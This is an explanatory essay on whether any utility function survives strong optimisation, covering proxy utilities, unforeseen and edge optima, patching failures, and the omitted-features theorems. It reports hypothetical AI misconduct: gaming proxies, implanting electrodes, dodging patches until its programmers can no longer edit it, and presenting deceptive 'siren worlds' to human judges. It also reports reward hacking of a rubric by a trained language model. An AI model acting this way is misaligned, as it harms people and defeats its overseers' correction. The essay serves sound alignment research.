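# Whether a utility function can be chosen so that its strong optimisation yields acceptable outcomes

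## The question and the terms it needs

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists use such functions to describe how people choose. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) also use them to set goals. They write a function, or fit one to examples, and build a system that looks for actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes. While the system is weak, a poorly chosen function does little harm, because the designers notice the problem and change the function. A very capable system may bring about something close to the highest-scoring outcome before anyone can step in. The question is whether a person can choose, in advance, a function whose highest-scoring outcome that person would accept.

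Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsalable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose the owner must instead give a scoring rule to an agent far more capable than any factory controller, and can never revise it. "Bottles produced" is a bad rule. "Bottles sold" is better, but the owner has to consider what an extremely capable agent could do to sell bottles, and "profit" raises the same worry. Each rule looks sensible for the range of things a factory manager would try, but the owner has to choose one for the much wider range of things the agent could do.

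### The terms, with a worked example

An outcome is the whole course of events that follows from an agent's actions, including side effects. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four outcomes. Two trains approach a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. The agent can let both trains go straight on, turn either one, or turn both, which makes them collide. Ten switches would give 1,024 outcomes and thirty would give more than a billion, so outside toy cases nobody can list and score every outcome.

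| Final setting of the switches | True utility u | Proxy utility û |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

True utility, written u, is the function that would express what the chooser values, whether or not anyone can write it down. Proxy utility, written û, is the function the agent optimises, which only approximates u. The optimum of a function is the available outcome to which it assigns the highest number, or several outcomes if they tie. In the train example, û agrees with u about three of the four outcomes, but the optimum of û is the crash, while the optimum of u is both trains going straight on.

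A ranking is enough to identify the best outcome, but agents usually choose between gambles. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one commenter imagines outcomes that get steadily better from A to E, and a choice between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the five outcomes have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the gambles tie at an average of 2.4, but if E is worth 5 instead, the second gamble wins by 3.0 to 2.4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet some weak consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. Their theorem fixes that function only up to scale and shift, so doubling every number and adding seven changes no decision. Comparing u with û number by number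 therefore requires a convention, and Cross and colleagues adopt one in which 0 stands for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best.

Optimisation power is how far an agent can push the world towards high-scoring outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring it by the fraction of all outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one the agent reached. The measure, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. An agent that reaches the second best of eight outcomes has a fraction of two in eight, or 2 bits. A result that only one random try in a million would match gives 19.9 bits. Optimisation is strong when the result lies near the optimum of a very large set of options.

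The measure has two weaknesses. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what exactly a million random tries would mean, and the count depends on which way of drawing outcomes one treats as random. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more bits of optimisation, though both are equally easy to press. This second complaint matters little for choosing a utility function, because the chooser has to live with the outcome, however easily the agent reached it.

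Cross and colleagues represent optimisation power as a number k that can be increased from zero. In one version, the Boltzmann optimiser, the agent multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e raised to the power of k times the outcome's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. As k grows, probability shifts towards the optimum.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. Going from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time is a move of 0.53 bits, and going to one that always lands heads is a move of 1 bit. If the four settings at the junction start out equally likely and the agent optimises û, the formulas give these figures:

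| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average û | Average u | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.03 bits |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.95 bits |
| Without limit | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 bits |

The proxy score rises while the true score falls. An agent that optimised u itself with k at 10 would reach an average u of 0.87, so raising k does no harm on its own.

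### Why existence is not the difficulty

If an agent can reach an acceptable outcome, some utility function has an acceptable optimum. One such function assigns 1 to that outcome and 0 to every other, so its optimum is acceptable however strong the agent is. At the junction, a function that assigns 1 to both trains going straight on and 0 to the other three settings would work.

Writing such a function means doing most of the agent's work in advance. To single out a world with a cure for cancer this way, the designer would have to describe that world, including the cure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, see the great promise of scoring outcomes in the opposite case, where a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer rewards an agent for doing it. To be useful in this way, a function has to rank outcomes its designer has never imagined.

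Whoever chooses the function also does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose A is excellent, B tolerable and C terrible, and the function gives 1 to A and 0 to the other two. The agent will choose A if it can, but if some medical fact rules A out, B and C tie and the function gives the agent no reason to prefer B. Someone who must choose the function before knowing the options therefore needs one whose highest-scoring outcomes are all acceptable in every set of options the agent might face. If that set could be any pair of outcomes, the function must rank every acceptable outcome above every unacceptable one, which is a much stronger requirement than ranking the right outcome first.

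Marklund and colleagues model this ignorance as an independence condition. Given the designer's true reward function, which corresponds to u, the proxy must be statistically independent of the environment, meaning the rule that links the agent's strategy to what happens. Designers may use all they know about their own values and their general expectations about the world, but nothing the agent will discover later. The agent knows the environment when it picks its strategy. The condition fits a function that is chosen once and never revised. A result proved under it may not hold for designers who watch the agent at work and correct the function as they learn.

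### What counts as an acceptable result

Suppose the railway currently makes train 1 turn, which is worth 0.4. Someone who insists on the best possible result will accept only 0.9. Someone who wants an improvement on the status quo will also accept 0.7. Someone who wants only to avoid disaster will accept 0.4 as well and reject only the crash.

All three standards appear in the literature, and authors do not always say which one they use. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the middle one, counting a policy as beneficial if it raises the expected value of the outcome by the programmer's own criterion. Marklund and colleagues use the lowest standard and define it with two baselines. The higher baseline, "contemporary value", is the best an agent could do knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot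 with random settings in its control network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower baseline is what results when a fully informed agent optimises an arbitrary function. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between the two. In their example of an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, the contemporary value is that of the grid as people run it now.

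In this discussion, an acceptable outcome is one that the chooser's present values would endorse, even if it is not the best. The choice of standard can determine the conclusion. If the world stayed for ever as it is today, nothing would be lost relative to the status quo, but the loss relative to the best available future might be enormous.

It is debatable whether outcomes should be judged by people's present values. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine that the ancient Greeks had coded their values into machines as a final goal. The machines would have preserved slavery, among other things, which we would now consider a tragedy but the Greeks might have endorsed. Muehlhauser and Bostrom infer that a utility function should leave room for moral progress, perhaps through an algorithm that works out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser.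 People can thus endorse an outcome now that they would reject after reflection, or the other way round. The two standards overlap, however, because many people already value their descendants' freedom to change their minds. For them, a future that froze today's opinions would be unacceptable even by their present values.

Choosing a good function is also a separate problem from getting a trained system to adopt it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a hypothetical programming system whose trainers reward it for useful changes to software, but which comes to pursue having people click the "merge" button that accepts a change. For a long time the two goals call for the same behaviour, because the best way to get the click is to write good code. Even if the trainers' specification were flawless, the system would still have a different goal. This training problem would remain if the choice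 of function were solved. The choice comes first logically, though, because a method that transferred any function faithfully into a machine would not help someone who had no acceptable function to transfer.

### Early statements of the problem

The worry is older than computers. The genies of folklore grant wishes literally, King Midas got the golden touch he wished for, and Wiener drew on "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. Wiener took such tales seriously because programs that learned to play checkers could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play, with tactics those people had not foreseen. He warned that a similar machine might one day learn from war games when to launch missiles. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted,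 the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He argued that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interfere, people need to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they really want. This advice is for the case in which nobody can revise the rule later.

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) moved the emphasis from haste to the structure of values. Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind with nearly all of human value except boredom, which spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Another mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they refer to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either.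 Later retellings often omit his qualification that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He claims only that more than one possible omission would do so. The essay leaves the full defence to a long series of earlier posts. Whether the claim holds, and for which kinds of error, is still disputed.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the failure "perverse instantiation": an agent achieves the goal as stated, but in a way its programmers never meant. John Danaher's commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies follows Bostrom's main example through successive attempts to fix the goal. An agent told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants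 electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. According to an excerpt from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy will at first give helpful answers and earn money, because it has no better method. Its performance improves with its ability until it can implant the electrodes, so its good record up to then is poor evidence that the optimum is acceptable.

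Bostrom agrees that such a clever system might know what its programmers meant. But its goal is to make people happy, and what they meant matters to it only as far as knowing it serves that goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reports the objection of Bill Hibbard and others that this picture is incoherent because reducing happiness to a count of smiling faces is hardly a sign of intelligence, while granting that poorly specified criteria are a real problem in AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. The objection casts some doubt on whether anyone will build a capable system around such a crude goal. It doesn't weaken the point about utility functions, since the highest-scoring outcome of a smile count is the same whether or not an agent that pursues it deserves to be called intelligent.

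## Why the highest-scoring outcome is often one nobody foresaw

A designer usually tests a utility function by imagining some things the agent might do, working out which would score highest, and asking whether that one would be welcome. Even if it would be, the agent may find an option the designer never considered that scores higher and does far less good, because it searches a larger set. Arbital calls this an unforeseen maximum. The designer may judge every imagined option correctly and still go wrong by assuming that the highest-scoring one is also the highest-scoring of everything the agent could do.

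### A worked example

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral utility function for an AI was its gain in compressing sensory data over time. An agent can store its observations more briefly when it discovers a regularity in them, so Schmidhuber expected an agent with this utility function to pursue science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the agent would instead build a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key. The stream would look random and be impossible to compress until the key appeared, and the agent could then compress all of it into a few lines, which would give it a large gain in compression.

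Suppose the agent's sensors take in one megabit a second, or 86,400 megabits a day. The scores for the first three options below are invented, but the last score follows from the set-up.

| Option | On the designer's list? | Megabits saved per day (û) | Worth to the designer (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compose music | Yes | 5 | 0.6 |
| Study the weather | Yes | 400 | 0.7 |
| Do physics and astronomy | Yes | 2,000 | 0.9 |
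| Encrypt a stream of zeros, then reveal the key | No | Almost 86,400 | 0.0 |

The number of bits saved can't exceed the number the sensors take in, so the device scores very close to the maximum. Science scores lower because much of what a telescope records is noise that no theory can compress.

Such options escape notice partly because designers can check only a small fraction of the possibilities. A designer who checks a thousand options out of a billion, with no idea which ones score well, has a one-in-a-million chance of checking the top one. Real designers do better because they look for high scorers. But Arbital suggests that their search is biased towards normal ways of meeting a goal that they would like, so they think of "do art and science" but not of the encryption device. If so, they tend to miss the options with a high û and a low u. Trials on a weak system may not reveal these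 options either, as with the electrodes in Bostrom's example.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a strict maximiser would have to evaluate a combinatorial explosion of possible sequences of steps, and would become less creative by shutting out every line of thought that doesn't contribute directly to its score. This is a fair reason to doubt that any agent will find the exact optimum of a rich function, but the argument here requires only one unlisted option that scores higher than every listed one. In Schmidhuber's case, an audience member found such an option during questions.

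### Why optima tend to lie at edges

Yudkowsky adds in *Edge instantiation* that the unforeseen option will usually be a strange extreme. When Bill Hibbard proposed training AIs to make humans smile, Yudkowsky replied that the real optimum was a universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces. The faces are tiny because the AI is maximising their number, and a fixed amount of matter makes the most faces when each is as small as possible. Ambiguity about what counts as a smile doesn't explain their size, since a randomly chosen object that looks like a smiling face need not be so small. Russell (2014) makes the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* that if the objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

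An agent can spend up to 10 units of resources on friendship, x, and fun, y, so the possible splits form a triangle. If the score is linear, such as 1.1x + y, each extra unit of a good adds the same amount however much there is already. From any point inside the triangle, the agent can move in a straight line along which the score doesn't fall. A linear score changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so the agent can continue to a side without lowering the score. It can then move along that side to a corner in the same way. Some corner is therefore always among the best points, though a whole side may tie with it.

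With diminishing returns each further unit adds less than the one before. Square roots have this property, and they move the optimum to a mixture:

| Score | Best split of 10 units |
|---|---|
| 1.1x + y | 10 friendship, 0 fun |
| 0.9x + y | 0 friendship, 10 fun |
| 1.1√x + √y | 5.5 friendship, 4.5 fun |
| 0.9√x + √y | 4.5 friendship, 5.5 fun |

If a designer misjudges the weight on friendship by 0.2, optimising the linear score produces a world with no friendship, while optimising the other score produces a slightly different mixture.

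*When Goodharting is optimal* describes the same effect in a robot that is unsure which of two squares it should occupy. If every turn on the correct square is worth the same, the robot goes to the slightly likelier square and stays there forever. If both rewards have even very mildly diminishing returns, it keeps moving between the two squares. The post suggests that people fear extreme optima partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns, while the functions they write down are linear. For example, they wouldn't consider twice as much friendship a fair exchange for losing all fun.

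The shape of the set of options also matters. If its outer boundary is well rounded, middling outcomes provide a fair amount of every good and small errors in the weights do little damage, whereas on a flat boundary a small error can move the outcome all the way to one end. But even a rounded boundary doesn't guarantee a balanced outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that has a curved boundary of options and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A utility function that increases with both can still peak where the agent has sacrificed all satisfaction to serve more meals.

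The optimum is therefore likely to be a corner when returns are constant or increasing and the goods compete for the same resources, and a mixture when returns diminish fast enough for every good in the function. Diminishing returns don't protect a good that the function omits. If freedom also needs some of the 10 units but doesn't appear in √x + √y, it gets none at the optimum.

*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the corner result to problems in general, on the grounds that many of them resemble the linear case. This rule of thumb fails where returns diminish. A mathematical extreme also doesn't have to be outlandish. Bauer's maximum principle extends the linear result to regions with curved sides, where an extreme point is one that doesn't lie between two others. *Allocating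 Common-Value Goods* (2025) applies the principle to a problem in market design, where the extreme point is a curve made of straight pieces with at most two kinks.

A utility function that peaks at an ordinary level of production can still reward extremely low variance and the extreme control needed to achieve it. In *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an AI has to keep widget production at 15 and loses points equal to the square of any deviation. Its expected loss is the variance of production plus the squared gap between average production and 15. An ordinary factory that averages exactly 15 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore loses 1 point on average. An agent that kept the same average but took over its suppliers and cut the standard deviation to 0.01 would lose only 0.0001 points on average.

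*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that Russell's observation applies to textbook problems, in which the optimiser knows the environment perfectly and can move freely from one state to another. A real agent has an imperfect model and can't undo some of its actions, so it may prefer to learn first and keep its options open. Commenters answered that learning could itself require extreme actions, such as building a telescope from a good part of the Earth's resources. The post also predicts that this caution will eventually end. Its argument is about when an agent would act, and has little bearing on which outcome scores highest.

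### Why patches tend to fail

According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when a search for some goal settles on an option and the programmers penalise it, the new optimum is often the most similar option that escapes the penalty. For example, if Schmidhuber's agent may not encrypt anything, it can mix the zeros with the output of a random-number generator and later reveal the number that started the generator, which saves almost as many bits.

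The entry describes an AI with the goal of human happiness. It does helpful things until it becomes capable enough to plan to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it switches to a new drug that isn't on the list. After broader penalties, it plans to have a separate machine give the heroin, then to pay humans to do so, then to run an advertising campaign. After the last patch, it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, and the problem seems fixed. By the time it thinks of altering brains to produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer edit it.

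*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* observes that an AI attempts a forbidden behaviour because its measure values that behaviour highly, so similar behaviours will probably score well too. This problem arises only when the set of options is rich. In noughts and crosses, a rule against the centre square works because anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other serves the same purpose. But nobody can list every chemical or trick that does roughly what heroin does. Even a category with a simple name, such as "poisonous", covers a set of molecules that is very complicated to describe.

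Douglas Lenat's early AI program Eurisko provides some evidence from practice. A commenter on the same post notes that it repeatedly found a nearby strategy in a naval wargame after the organisers changed the rules. People do something similar when a law blocks a profitable scheme and they switch to one that only just complies with the law's wording.

A system might do better by generalising from patches than by obeying each one separately. A robot told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. One commenter expects neural networks to help, since they tend to fit simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler fit to the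 data than any rule about what they wanted. It is also uncertain whether a robot could infer a rule against imprisoning children from rules about vases, cats and paintings.

In the discussion under Arbital's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of the argument but concludes that sensible people won't build a design that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because it "looks totally doomed". The reply is that advanced agents will probably maximise something over a rich set of options at some stage, whatever their designers intended. Someone who must choose a function once is in a worse position than the programmers in the heroin story, who could at least see each bad plan before writing the next patch.

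### Searching for outcomes that look good

Another safeguard is to have people inspect the optimum before the agent brings it about. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that this also fails if the search is strong enough. In his thought experiment, an evil superintelligence can only design future worlds and show them to human judges, who approve or reject them. Because a whole future is much more complicated than any inspection of it, the designer can fill the visible parts with whatever the judges find irresistible and hide suffering where they won't look. Armstrong calls such a future a siren world. Siren worlds are among the possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so a search through all possible futures for the one that judges rate highest could find one without anyone intending to deceive.

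Good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds, since hiding misery takes a large apparatus. Armstrong accepts this but also warns of "marketing worlds", which are optimised to make a good impression but hide no special evil. Suppose one superintelligence looks after free and happy people, while another runs human-like puppets whose behaviour it fully controls. If a judge scores both populations for happiness, the puppets should score higher, because they can be made to act however the judge finds most convincing, while happy people don't devote their lives to convincing an observer. The judge's verdict is the proxy û here, and the search selects for errors in it.

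The argument assumes that looking as good as possible competes with being good; otherwise a thorough search would do no harm. Where the two compete, Armstrong recommends searching less. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, a random sample of 10^110 worlds would contain about ten billion acceptable ones and have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of containing a dangerous one. A sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain neither. Armstrong also suggests considering only the futures that could follow from 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million. Nobody knows the true frequencies, so nobody can calculate how large the search should be. A critic adds that settling for a less impressive world doesn't make it better in other respects unless something else in the search selects for those too.

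### The step from unfamiliar to bad

The optimum of a rich function is therefore likely to be unfamiliar, but that doesn't make it bad. A strong chess program wins with moves its programmers never imagined, and they are delighted, because the rules of chess define checkmate completely. A cure for cancer would also be an unforeseen optimum. Marklund and colleagues think that capable agents with fixed goals tend towards catastrophe, but they describe most known cases of systems exploiting flaws in their objectives as benign, and note that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective.

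The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an argument that the true utility u and the proxy utility û are correlated among familiar options, but not over a much larger set. Learning that an outcome has the highest possible û then gives us no information about its u. We should expect its u to be that of a random outcome, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anybody. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it leaves open when and why the correlation breaks down.

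*The reverse Goodhart problem* shows that optimising a proxy doesn't by itself imply a bad outcome. Suppose one person's true utility is u and another's is 2û − u. In familiar circumstances, where u and û are nearly equal, û is a good proxy for both. If an agent then pushes û to 10 while u falls to 2, the second person gets 18. Any argument that optimising û ends badly must therefore rely on something particular to human values. Commenters reply that the second person's utility includes û, which is a good reason for the two to stay aligned, and that without such a reason we should expect them to diverge. Anyone who relies on a proxy must therefore explain what keeps it aligned with u far from familiar circumstances.

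*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition that limits the loss from optimising an imperfect utility function. Suppose the agent maximises û, the intended utility function is u, and the two share a scale and never differ by more than ε for any option. Let a be the best option by u, and b the one the agent picks. Then u(a) ≤ û(a) + ε ≤ û(b) + ε ≤ u(b) + 2ε, where the second inequality holds because b has the highest û. If the error is at most 0.05 everywhere, the agent's choice is therefore at most 0.1 worse than the best option by u. A small error on tested examples gives no such guarantee, because the error may be much larger for options that only optimisation reaches.

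In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out a different argument for a bad result, one that doesn't treat the optimum as random. It begins with the premise that people can't specify their values perfectly. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt the surroundings people need to stay alive, because it can dismantle almost anything for resources. Restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent, which can work through other people or take actions nobody foresaw. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the argument succeeds, and conclude that a model able to test it might be too complicated for anyone to analyse.

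Carlsmith points out that the random-outcome argument sets no minimum on how much two utility functions must differ for it to apply. Humans also have different values, so the argument would seem to imply that a future shaped by almost anyone else would be bad. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than that, which suggests that small differences in values don't always have such large effects.

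Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the step for functions that a system learns from examples. A person writing values down from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Systems trained on many photographs almost never produce a face without a nose, and Grace sees no reason why learned values should be much worse. The comparison supports the claim that a learned function can be accurate about typical cases. But a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a strong optimiser would search possible outcomes for the one that its learned utility function scores highest.

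## What happens when the function leaves out something we value

When an agent divided 10 units between friendship and fun, it gave none to freedom because the score didn't include freedom. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under fairly general assumptions every omitted good gets nothing. They then ask when this leaves people worse off.

### The model and its first result

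In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, and u rises with each of them. Raising any feature uses more of a limited resource, and the agent can reach only states that stay within the limit. Each feature also has a lower bound. The proxy û depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The agent starts from the present state and moves through states within the resource limit until û is as high as possible.

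Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and u is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. In the simulation, u rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two features the proxy contains. If the proxy û is the sum of revenue and engagement and no feature can go below zero, û is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two features are zero, which makes u about 14.1. The highest possible u is 20, reached when all four features are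 5.

We can prove by contradiction that every unmentioned feature ends at its lower bound. Suppose the agent has settled on a state with the highest possible û while diversity is still above its lower bound. Reducing diversity slightly frees some resources and leaves û unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on diversity. The agent can use those resources to raise revenue a little, which gives a feasible state with a higher û. This contradicts the assumption that û was already as high as possible.

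Sven Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proof never uses the assumption that u rises with the features in û. The result therefore also covers a proxy that people choose only because it usually accompanies what they value. For example, a university department might maximise its publication count because productive researchers tend to do good work. Research improves at first, but time is limited, so the department eventually sends journals many variations of the same paper.

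The proof requires every feature to use resources that the agent could spend elsewhere. Economists call two tasks complements when effort on one makes effort on the other easier, a case that *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) contrasts with tasks that compete. If keeping workers healthy saves more resources in making widgets than it uses, an agent that maximises widgets will look after their health, but only up to the level that is best for widgets.

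The result also assumes that the agent's only objective is û. Economists have studied a milder case since 1991, when Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a bonus for one task draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. As VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains, it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this theory to an AI that gives weight to both its score and the true goal. They prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should and typically get less, though not necessarily the minimum.

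Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two equally valuable tasks, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and only one task counts towards the score. The true goal, u, is the total value of both tasks, and the best division is 5 and 5. An agent that gives equal weight to the score and u spends 2 units on the unmeasured task, and u falls only from 4.47 to 4.24. If the score has 90% of the weight, the unmeasured task gets about 0.1 units and u is 3.46. The harm therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives the score, and a strong optimiser of a fixed function gives it all the weight.

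### How bad the result must be

A feature at its lower bound is not necessarily a disaster. To show when it is one, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of all states that are within the cost limit and have a true utility of at least v, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness holds if, for every v, this set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that exceeds the cost limit or is worth less than v.

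Given Compactness, for any value v, however low, and any proxy that omits at least one feature, optimising û leaves u at v or below if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. The argument extends the earlier proof. Compactness ensures that, among the states where u is at least v, one has the highest û. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted feature a little further, if the lower bound permits, and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy. û is then higher than in any state where u is at least v, so an agent that maximises û must end up with u below v. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without Compactness the guarantee fails for some proxy.

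Neth gives a counterexample in which the cost limit is x + y ≤ 5, u is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Within the lower bounds, the agent can always exchange a unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. The state with the most y is therefore also the best state, whatever the lower bounds are.

The theorem describes only where the process ends, not how soon u starts to fall. It applies only if the lower bounds are low enough.

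### Neth's example

Neth's main example shows how much the outcome depends on the features' lower bounds. The two features, happiness x and beauty y, cannot fall below 0. The cost limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty.

Equal levels of the two features use equal resources, and each increase uses more than the last, so the best state has equal amounts of both. Then 2^x = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and u is about 6.64. An agent that maximises the proxy reduces y to 0, which still uses 2^0 = 1 unit of resources. That leaves 19 for happiness, so x and u are both about 4.25.

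Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), and the agent uses up spare resources before it takes any from beauty:

| State (x, y) | Proxy û = x | True utility u = x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the start | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0), the proxy's optimum | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the agent does it because its proxy omits beauty. People end up 1.75 worse off than they began. If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, u starts at 4 and ends at 4.25, so the same agent with the same proxy leaves people slightly better off. On the way, the world can pass through (4, 2), where u is 6.

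Compactness holds in this example, but optimising the proxy from (2, 2) does no harm, because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −100, the agent would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and u would be about −96. Neth therefore considers Compactness too weak in one respect, since it doesn't imply that optimising the proxy makes things worse than they are now.

In another respect, Compactness is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value. If u can never fall below some number, let v be that number. Every state is then worth at least v, so the set in question contains every state within the cost limit and has no bound towards low values of the features. But proxies can surely fail even when utility has a lower limit. Neth uses an S-shaped curve to convert x + y into a score between 0 and 1, keeping all states in the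 same order. Compactness then fails, though the agent still goes to the same corner and people still prefer the starting state. The 0 to 1 scale that Cross and colleagues use would also violate Compactness.

### Two replacement conditions

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest u has some unmentioned feature above its lower bound. The proxy's optimum has every unmentioned feature at its lower bound, so under Minimal Balance it can't be the best state. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is now above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are today.

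In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. No state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

The three conditions correspond to different standards of acceptability. If Minimal Balance holds, a proxy is unacceptable to someone who insists on the best possible outcome. If Actual Balance holds, it is unacceptable to someone who wants an improvement on the status quo. If Compactness holds and the lower bounds are low enough, it is unacceptable even to someone who wants only to avoid disaster. Neth's conditions also require less of u, because neither requires measuring how much better one state is than another. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how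 states rank.

Neth also measures the size of the failure. The ideal loss is the best possible u minus u at the proxy's optimum, about 2.4 in the example. Finding out what people really value and maximising that would be worth doing if the effort reduced u by less than 2.4. The actual loss is u at the present state minus u at the proxy's optimum, which is 1.75 if the present state is (3, 3) and −0.25 if it is (2, 2).

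Neth supports Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that people shouldn't change it radically when they can't measure everything that matters. This is plausible if the proxy omits something like freedom or friendship, but less plausible if the proxy is a long, careful list that omits only minor goods, because people might accept losing a minor good completely in exchange for large gains elsewhere. Once we know that every unmentioned feature ends at its lower bound, Actual Balance is almost the conclusion itself, so the dispute is about whether the proxy omits anything people couldn't bear to lose.

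### Incomplete checklists in practice

Developers often train language models on open-ended questions using a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. Another model marks each answer against the criteria, and the marks add up to a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions this way and had three stronger models compare its answers with its answers from before training. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

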